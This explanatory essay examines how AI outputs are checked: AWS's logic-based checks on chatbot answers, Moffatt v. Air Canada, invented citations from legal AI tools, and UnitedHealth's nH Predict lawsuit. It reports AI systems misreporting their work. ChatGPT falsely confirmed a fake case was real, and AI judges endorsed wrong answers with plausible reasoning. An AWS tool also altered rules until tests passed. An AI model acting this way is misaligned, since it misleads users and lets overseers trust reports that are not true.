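- Visitors can cover up to half of their final admission with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off.
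- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. Without credits, that is true:

($37.50 × 0.6 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75

With credits, the discount shrinks and the fee rises to $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. Half of that is about $19, so the senior can use 15 credits, which cost $9:

($38.125 − $15 + $9) × 1.1 = $35.34

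The senior can get in with six cents to spare. When asked to judge the chatbot's answer, two Claude models from 2025 called it valid. They assumed, without doing the calculation, that credits could not help because of the smaller discount.

The solver returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the senior uses credits and gets in, and another in which the senior uses none and doesn't. It cannot rule the answer out because the rules treat the number of credits as an unknown fact rather than a choice. Most people would call the answer wrong, since anyone can choose to buy credits. The solver did not find the answer valid either, so a cautious company would not show it to the visitor.

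This verdict depends on what "final expense" means. An and colleagues define it as everything the visitor spends, including the price of the credits. A park might instead tax the admission fee before the visitor uses any credits, as shops often do with vouchers. If the credit limit is still based on the untaxed fee, the visit with credits costs $38.125 × 1.1 − $15 + $9 = $35.94. The visit without credits is then cheaper, at $35.75, so "not enough" becomes valid.

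The answer also depends on whether "final admission" includes the tax. If it does, the senior can use 20 credits. The 25% discount saves $9.38 but triggers a $10 fee, so a senior who uses credits would do better to decline the discount, if the park allows that.

| Reading of the policy | Cheapest visit | Is "not enough" valid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax on what the visitor spends | $35.34 | No |
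| Tax on the fee before credits | $35.75 | Yes |
| The same, but the credit limit includes tax | $33.94 | No |
| Tax on the fee before credits, and seniors may decline the discount | $35.25 | No |

All four verdicts are logically correct. The park has to say which reading of its policy it meant, and it may not have noticed that more than one was possible.

### What "99% soundness" measures

In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. An and colleagues use the word for a rate, namely one minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals. They tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each three times, with rules that nobody had vetted. In 1,689 decisions there were 10 false approvals:

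soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards withholding approval. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, while one that approved everything would score 67%, because about two-thirds of the answers were valid. So they also report how many valid answers the service approved, which was 169 out of 1,131, or 14.9%. Of the service's 179 approvals, 5.6% were wrong.

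They chose soundness because companies that run chatbots wanted to know how likely any given request is to end in a false approval. A customer who has received an approved answer would care more about the 5.6%. That figure depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and in this test a third of the answers were wrong. If a better chatbot gave 500 wrong answers in 10,000, and the service approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test, it would approve about 1,420 of the right answers and nine of the wrong ones, so 0.6% of approvals would be wrong.

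But this assumes that the service catches real mistakes as well as it caught the ones in the test. An and colleagues made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion, and they note that real errors may look different. Since each answer was run three times, the 10 false approvals could come from as few as four answers.

AWS's advertising is harder to reconcile with these results. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A buyer could easily take this to mean that the service approves 99% of correct answers, but in the test it approved 14.9%. Its accuracy was 42.4% when every decision was counted as either right or wrong. AWS explains in a note in *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* that the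 99% figure is the rate of correct findings "given an unambiguous translation". The figure therefore excludes cases in which the language models disagreed about what the text meant.

An and colleagues ran other methods on the same answers:

| Method | False approvals | Valid answers approved | Approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LINC | 1 | 6.6% | 1.3% | 99.9% |
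| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 14.9% | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| The same, with one translation instead of three | 27 | 28.0% | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 30 | 32.4% | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 55.0% | 7.3% | 97.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 86.3% | 10.8% | 93.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, judging whole responses | 274 | 87.6% | 21.7% | 83.8% |

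LINC also translates text into logic, but it retranslates the document for every question, and it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases. The language-model judges read the policy and the answer, then give a verdict without using a solver. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several answers from a model, and FACTS Grounding asks a model whether the document supports the response.

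The comparison least favorable to AWS is with the single judge that used extended reasoning. It approved almost four times as many valid answers as Automated Reasoning checks, and its approvals were wrong only slightly more often (7.3% versus 5.6%). With so few false approvals, that difference could be chance. Much of the service's higher soundness seems to come from approving fewer answers. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and a current one would probably do better, though better models should also improve AWS's translations.

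The solver lists the rules behind each verdict so a person can check them, an advantage these scores don't measure. The two Claude models, by contrast, supported their wrong verdicts on the park ticket with plausible calculations.

### The case for caution

An and colleagues argue that low coverage is acceptable in regulated industries. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells people they qualify for a loan at 0% interest and the check approves that answer, it does harm on a large scale. An answer that fails the check can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff.

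When a language model used the solver's feedback to rewrite rejected answers about six businesses' policies, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Most of the gain came from answers that had left out a condition, which the solver's two scenarios make easy to spot. The same service judged the rewritten answers, though, so some of them may have passed because of a gap in the rules. Results from the original test, which included 14 questions that the documents could not answer, reduce this concern somewhat. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service had approved an answer to one of these questions, compared with nine for the three language-model judges and all 14 for each of three other methods.

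After three rounds, over half of the answers to the six businesses' questions still lack approval. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and a company without enough staff may be tempted to show unapproved answers anyway. The service does not prevent this, because it only reports findings and leaves the company's software to act on them. Withholding unapproved answers also hurts people who need an answer today. A false approval can hurt the customer as easily as the company, since the service can wrongly approve an answer such as "you are not entitled to a refund."

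### An airline's refund rules

An and colleagues also tested how much human vetting helps, using the airline Ryanair's refund policy. They wrote or generated 62 test items and decided the right verdict for each by hand. With unvetted rules, the service approved 11 of the 44 valid items and 2 of the 18 others. After people spent several hours vetting the rules, it approved 20 of the valid items and none of the others.

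Some of this work involved repairing the translated rules. The policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel even though their flight operated, and only later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The language model had translated both parts as unconditional rules, so a question about such a passenger returned "impossible", along with the two contradictory rules. The programming language Catala avoids this problem with built-in support for exceptions.

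Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can also claim. It is also unclear how the policy treats a death on the day of travel rather than before it. Whoever vets the rules has to choose an answer, and whoever labels the test items has to make the same choice. A perfect score therefore shows that the rules match the labels, but Ryanair or a court might read the policy differently.

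The sample is also small. A checker that wrongly approved one in ten invalid items would still approve none of the 18 about 15% of the time. And only about a third of the 62 items were new to the people who had revised the rules.

Longer documents are much harder to vet. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Since February 2026, AWS has tried to help reviewers by showing which passage each rule came from, according to its *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). For legal prose, AWS suggests that customers first have a language model rewrite the text as clear rules. This may well improve the translation, but it adds another step that no proof covers.

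In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced two tools that revise the rules automatically. One merges overlapping variables and rewrites vague descriptions. The other changes the rules until they pass the customer's tests, and a person then accepts or rejects the result.

AWS demonstrates the second tool on a parental leave policy that grants leave after six months of employment. The service approves an answer telling a part-time employee of eight months that they qualify, although part-time employees should not. The tool adds a rule excluding part-time employees and deletes the six-month rule, after which all four tests pass. Deleting the six-month rule avoids a contradiction between the two rules for this employee, but the obvious correction was to limit it to full-time staff. Without it, the solver can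 no longer prove that anyone is entitled to leave, unless another rule grants it.

AWS warns that changing rules to pass tests can make them less faithful to the source document, and recommends comparing scores for how accurately the rules reflect the document before and after the change. It also advises customers to trust the test results over the list of changes. In this example that would be a mistake, because the list shows that a rule is missing even though four tests pass.

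AWS has since applied the approach to actions as well as answers. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service launched in December that blocks an AI agent's commands to other software if they violate a company's policies. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, arguing that even small error rates add up over many steps. A command to refund $200 on a particular booking should need less interpretation than a sentence from a chatbot, but someone still has to translate the refund policy correctly and make sure that the booking details are correct.

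### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page with the rule that the airline does not accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew the next day, applied within the 90 days and spent months exchanging emails with Air Canada without getting the refund.

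Automated Reasoning checks could probably have caught this. The chatbot's answer would have been invalid under rules taken from the linked page, and the rule is simple enough that the translation should not have been difficult.

But the dispute was about more than whether the answer matched the policy. It went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out what Moffatt had to show, on a balance of probabilities:

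- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

A solver could have helped with the second point, but Air Canada's defence mostly concerned the others. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. AWS's service uses the policy document as the standard for checking the chatbot's answers, but to Moffatt both were statements by the same airline.

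If Air Canada had used such a service, the records might have mattered in deciding whether the airline was negligent. Vetted rules and a log of approved answers would have been some evidence of reasonable care. If the log showed that the airline's software had received an "invalid" finding and displayed the answer anyway, that would have been evidence of negligence.

Air Canada supplied few records. It relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not provide the relevant part, so Rivers rejected that defence. The airline also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped its case, and accepted the figure of $380 per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

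In February 2024, Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. A computer could have verified the arithmetic behind the award, which appears to be wrong. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, for a total of $1,640.36, but the total in the decision is $1,630.36. The reduced fare to Toronto, with taxes and charges, comes to $464.23, but the figure in the decision is $474.23. With both sums corrected, Air Canada would have owed Moffatt another $20.

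## Legal research tools and invented court cases

Legal research tools are harder to check than Air Canada's chatbot, whose answer anyone could compare with a page on the airline's website. A lawyer's argument usually relies on earlier court decisions, of which there are millions, and AI tools that search and summarize them sometimes misreport a decision or make one up. A program can catch some of these mistakes, but others take a lawyer to find, and good lawyers disagree on some points.

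### Five questions about one passage

John Farris pleaded guilty to federal crimes in Kentucky, and the judge increased his sentence for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. On appeal, his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, told the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that it had reversed such increases on similar facts. Howe attributed the words "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient" to a 2013 decision, *United States v. Washington*. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) explains what is wrong with this passage.

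The cited case, *Washington*, is a real decision. A program can determine whether a case exists by looking for a database entry with the right name, court and page reference, assuming that the database is complete. Searching for the name alone isn't enough, because courts that expose an invented case usually name it in their own decisions, which the search would also find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses the choices legal databases have had to make about how to display invented cases.

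The quoted words do not appear in the cited case, and the judges could not find anything similar in any relevant authority. A program can check a quotation with a text search that allows for brackets and omissions. A match would prove little by itself, though, since the words could come from a dissent or from an argument that the court went on to reject.

Nothing in the *Farris* opinion suggests that a later court has overruled the cited case. Legal databases flag overruled cases, and a program can read the flags, but someone has to decide which cases get one. A red flag in Westlaw, one of the two dominant US legal databases, means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the lawyer needs.

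*Washington* does not support the claim, because the court upheld the increase. Anyone who read the decision would see this, and a current language model probably would too. Whether two cases have "similar facts" is harder to judge, because it depends on which differences matter.

Nobody knows yet whether a court would accept the argument. The judges removed Howe, ordered new briefs from another lawyer and left the merits open, so Farris might still win. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks AI errors in court, says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers win despite invented citations "because they were right on the merits".

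### How many invented citations courts have found

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case about an injury on a flight. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, according to Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. When the court asked to see the decisions, the lawyers submitted fake copies generated by ChatGPT.

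The programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers, a view he calls naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Charlotin's database had 206 cases in July 2025, as NPR (2025) reported, and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

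Some of the decline could also come from errors becoming harder to spot. In the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) notes that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases. The database also includes these, but only if someone catches them.

By October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases in Britain (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026 alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

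Courts have an advantage in catching these errors because each side has a reason to check the other's citations. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff noticed that a government lawyer had invented quotations and misstated what cases held. Scientific papers have no opposing party to check their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 references to works that do not exist, and that journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

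### Why such an easy check doesn't happen

Looking up a case takes a minute, but courts generally accept filings without doing so, so the person filing has to check. Many filers have no lawyer and no subscription to a legal database. Others leave the work to someone else. Howe had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, then spent six hours adding to its draft without properly checking the citations.

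Some people may not realize they are relying on AI. In 2026 a senior English prosecutor cited a nonexistent case that reportedly came from an AI answer in a web search, according to a Guardian story quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

Knowing the risks doesn't always prevent these errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed invented quotations. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A program that searches for quotations would have found nothing wrong with the corrected filing, because those quotations were gone.

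Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, and a court could run one on every filing. That would probably stop most citations of invented cases. It would do less to stop citations of real cases that don't support the claim, which are the main problem with paid legal research tools.

### What counts as a hallucination

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a legal database and then give the documents they find to a language model along with the user's question. In 2024 LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A team led from Stanford University tested such claims with 202 questions that it had registered in advance (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?*, 2025).

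The team first had to define a correct answer. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate because the answer is true and the source supports it. "No" is a hallucination, and so is "yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. A "yes" without a source or a refusal to answer counts as incomplete.

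LexisNexis's links did lead to real documents, so the company could defend its slogan on a narrower definition. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool citing the school desegregation case *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet that definition. When they asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by a fictional judge, it returned a real case by someone else.

These were the results in spring 2024:

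| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product like Westlaw, looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it gave so few complete answers. About 46% of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without access to a database.

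The labels came from people with legal training and served as the reference standard for scoring outputs, since the truth could not be observed directly. To test this standard, a fourth evaluator who had seen only the written criteria relabelled 48 answers and agreed with the first label on 41. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good for work of this kind, but experts still disagreed on about one answer in seven after the team had spelled out what it meant by "correct".

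### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's tool. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters complained that the team had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it was not built to do. The company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, but now it agreed. When the team ran its questions on the Westlaw tool in May 2024, the tool hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two.

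Thomson Reuters replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. It suggested that the study had included kinds of questions customers rarely ask. Some were odd, such as one about a pedestrian who steals sunlight from solar panels, but the tools generally did best on false-premise questions like this one. The other questions were deliberately difficult, and Magesh and colleagues do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. In its reply, Thomson Reuters didn't define accuracy or list its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between its figure and the study's comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading.

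Counting whole answers as right or wrong also puts long answers at a disadvantage. Westlaw's averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, and 17% of the shorter answers contained one, the figure for the longer answers would be

1 − 0.83^(350/219) ≈ 26%.

Length could therefore explain roughly half of the difference between the two tools.

In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Mike Dahn, who was in charge of Westlaw's products, argues that some errors matter much more than others. He considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer fairly harmless, because a lawyer who opens the source will notice. Magesh and colleagues think real but irrelevant sources may be more dangerous than invented ones, because they are harder to spot. Who is right depends on whether lawyers open the sources and read them carefully.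 Dahn accepts that even with an error rate of 1%, lawyers would have to check every answer.

The rates in the table are out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool in 2024, and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer research products and ChatGPT with human lawyers, and all four scored somewhat higher than the lawyers. Vals AI did not test the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters tools. Howe's brief shows that CoCounsel could still invent quotations after its 2025 launch, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

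### Why competent lawyers disagree

Two graders can disagree without either being mistaken, even if a senior lawyer then settles the disagreement. Suppose a court once upheld a longer sentence for a man who recruited drug couriers and told them where to go. A new defendant only passed on his boss's instructions. The prosecutor reads the old decision as covering anyone who gives instructions, while the defence lawyer reads it as covering only people who decide what the instructions are. Both readings fit the old decision, because the man in that case both decided the instructions and gave them, so the court didn't need to choose between the readings.

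As with the park ticket, a solver's verdict would depend on which reading of the precedent someone gave it. Precedents, like statutes, can have open texture, which here lasts until a court picks a reading. Magesh and colleagues warn that there may be no documents that settle a new question. A research tool that confidently presented either reading as settled law would be wrong, even if a court later adopted that reading.

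### What courts punish

When courts decide whether to punish a lawyer, they ask whether the lawyer checked the sources and told the truth about it. They cannot punish everyone who makes a losing argument, because reasonable lawyers disagree. In US federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry first. In *Mata*, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, mainly because they had defended the invented cases instead of admitting the mistake. They also had to write to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

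England's High Court took a similar approach in June 2025 in *Ayinde v Haringey*. A trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases while representing a homeless man who was suing a London council. She denied using AI to find them. The court held that her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings whether she had used AI or had knowingly cited fake cases, but it did not start them, partly because she was inexperienced. In a second case, which the court heard together with the first, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

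In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for filings that contained more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The court did not need to establish that they had used AI. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) quotes the court's standard that no filing should contain a citation, "however generated", that a lawyer has not personally read and verified.

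A lawyer can also be fined for invented quotations after winning the appeal. In *Fletcher*, the Texas lawyer Heather Hersh defended a colleague whom a judge had ordered to pay about $33,000 for suing without investigating the claim. The Fifth Circuit cancelled that order in January 2026. Six weeks later it fined Hersh $2,500 because her brief contained 16 invented quotations. She had blamed publicly available online versions of the cases, so the judges searched the websites and found none of the quotations.

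Lawyers who mislead the court about their use of AI can face severe penalties. *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer for six months over AI-invented material and false statements about how he had used AI. By contrast, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge fined two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

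To judge diligence, a court needs to know how a lawyer produced a filing, which is rarely clear from the text. The judges in *Farris* first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They ordered Howe to supply copies of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved and how he had checked the citations. They were asking for a process record, which is stored information on how an output was produced, but Howe had to put it together afterwards, largely from memory. He admitted everything. The judges credited his candour but denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

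The Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone who files a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea because lawyers already had a duty to be accurate. At least one US state has since changed its rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately. Signing such a certificate might remind a busy lawyer to check, but a judge who doubts it would still have to look up the cases.

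## Insurers' algorithms and the question of medical need

Nobody can look up how many days of nursing care a patient needs the way a judge can look up a cited case. In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealth, paid for his care in a nursing facility from July 1 to July 20, then stopped on the grounds that more days were "not medically necessary". According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), his family appealed without success and paid at least $12,000 a month for his care until he died a year later.

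His estate now leads a class action in Minnesota over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will stay in such facilities. All the plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

### Three lengths of stay

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed the program. The plaintiffs say it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the program's outputs, which include the expected length of stay, how much function the patient is likely to regain and where similar patients went afterwards.

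Suppose nH Predict estimates from similar patients' stays that a woman with a broken hip will spend 17 days in a nursing facility. She needs daily physical therapy until day 24, when she can climb the stairs to her flat, and then help with washing and dressing until day 40. Medicare covers a nursing facility only while a patient needs skilled care every day, so her coverage should end on day 24, even if similar patients did stay 17 days and she still needs help until day 40.

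The prediction looks like the easiest of the three to check, but it can affect the day she leaves, so comparing it with that day is not a reliable test. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, as predicted, she will probably leave that day, and the prediction will look perfect. If her stay then goes into the database, it will also shift later predictions towards 17.

Medical need is harder to check because it depends on what would happen if a patient went home earlier or later, and doctors see only one of those outcomes. Carol Clemens, another plaintiff, went home in January 2024 after UnitedHealth ended her coverage and an independent reviewer upheld the decision. She fell three days later and was soon in hospital with a brain bleed. This suggests she left too early, but she might have fallen even after a longer stay.

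The coverage conditions are the part that could be put into logic. Slightly simplified, they are:

Medicare covers a day in a nursing facility if the patient has used no more than 100 days in this period of illness, needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation daily, and can, as a practical matter, get that care only as an inpatient in such a facility.

A program can count to 100. It can also check "daily" from a list of the services the patient requires, because Medicare generally accepts therapy on five days a week. Making that list takes clinical judgement, since someone has to decide whether the woman needs a therapist or could do the exercises with her daughter. "As a practical matter" depends on her stairs, her daughter's job and whether a therapist can visit her at home. A program would have to take these answers as inputs, as it would for "good character" in the British Nationality Act.

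An insurer could still prove useful properties of its software, such as that it never issues a denial unless a physician has entered an answer for each condition. It could even prove that the software ignores the prediction, so that two files differing only in nH Predict's estimate always lead to the same decision. But that proof would not rule out a physician seeing "17 days" on the screen and being swayed by it.

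### How a prediction could affect a denial

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth uses nH Predict in place of doctors. They say the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days and disciplined employees who deviated. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the target to naviHealth's internal documents. One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to averages over many patients.

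UnitedHealth denies all this. It says about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict".

But the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. The prediction could therefore affect denials even if no physician saw it. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage a week earlier than one reviewed on day 24. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators set the final schedule using their own clinical judgement.

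A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, more than doubled after naviHealth took over its reviews in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the additional denials were wrongful. They could have been for unnecessary stays that UnitedHealth used to pay for, and Congress did intend Medicare Advantage to control costs.

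### The court asks who decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The breach-of-contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is now about who made the decisions rather than whether they were medically right, so Lokken's estate could win or lose whether or not he was ready to go home on July 20.

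This fits one of the plaintiffs' theories of damages, that members overpaid for plans that promised a human review they did not get (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). In response, UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices a company has filed with a regulator.

In September 2025, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused UnitedHealth's request to start with the narrow question of whether nH Predict replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also show how it evaluated,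 paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care.

It does not have to produce the source code, the data, or the rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. An engineer would probably have asked for those first, but these materials would mainly show how the program arrives at 17 days, while the contract dispute is about what people did with that number.

Elkins postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. In September 2026 she allowed UnitedHealth to add its new defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). No class had been certified at that point, as UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) states. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. The *Scheduling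 Order* (2026) in that case allows arguments over class certification until April 2027.

### The "90% error rate"

The best-known claim in the case is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. It rests on two figures, that patients appeal about 0.2% of denials and that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. If both are right, the denials known to be wrong are

0.2% × 90% = 0.18% of all denials.

Nobody has reviewed the other 99.8%. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, they could all be right or all be wrong. The true share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.18% to

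0.18% + 99.8% = 99.98%.

The 90% figure would apply to all denials only if patients who appeal were typical of those who don't. They probably aren't, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a relative who can argue it. (Frank Perry, another plaintiff, is married to a physician, who got one denial changed by phoning the company.) But some of the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal.

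The two figures are also weak. The 0.2% comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly cover people under 65. The plaintiffs give no source for the 90%, which they state "upon information and belief". Potter gives better figures for Medicare Advantage in 2023. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Taking 80% as the success rate puts the share of wrong denials between 9.6% and 97.6%. The lower limit is more than 50 times the earlier one, but the range is still too wide to tell whether the typical denial is right.

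A reversal doesn't always mean the denial was wrong. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge, in order to avoid a ruling. If so, some reversals show only that the company gave up. Other reversals come after the patient's doctor sends records the insurer had not seen.

An appeal ruling also applies only to a patient's needs at a particular time. Glennette Kell's leg was immobilized after surgery when UnitedHealth ended her coverage in September 2023. An independent reviewer ruled that stopping her care was not appropriate. UnitedHealth then issued another denial, and two weeks after the first ruling the same reviewer decided that she no longer needed skilled care, although she still couldn't walk. The reviewer might have been right both times, if her need for skilled care had ended in between, or wrong once. Anyone who counts reversed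 denials as errors should also count denials upheld on appeal as correct, and Clemens and Perry each lost several appeals.

### Reviewing denials at random

An independent team could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Suppose it reviews 400 and finds 60 wrong, or 15%. With the usual margin of error, between about 12% and 19% of all unappealed denials would be wrong. If the successful appeals of 2023 were all decided correctly, adding them would put the share of all denials that are wrong between about 20% and 26%, compared with 9.6% to 97.6% without the review. The team would not need to assume anything about why some patients appeal and others don't.

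The inspector general of the US health department published a similar review in 2022, using a random sample of 250 denials of advance approval from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Physicians examined the medical records where necessary. About 13% of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules, which is a lot of patients but far below the 80% or so that one might infer from appeals.

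This 13% isn't an error rate for nH Predict, because the sample covered many kinds of care and all of the denials dated from the first week of June 2019, a few weeks before naviHealth started reviewing care for UnitedHealth's members. A comparable study for this case would sample nursing facility stays, including ones UnitedHealth ended and ones it extended, and compare the denials with the dates nH Predict had predicted.

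### Experts as the reference standard

A random review still depends on what its reviewers count as wrong. Regulators of medical devices face the same problem when a company wants to sell an AI that reads scans. Sometimes a later test, such as a biopsy, shows whether the AI was right. Otherwise the company usually builds a reference standard from a panel of qualified experts, who read each case separately without seeing the AI's answer. The company then combines their readings using a rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote. In its guidance on software that detects abnormalities in radiology images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies to describe the experts, how their readings were combined and how much they varied.

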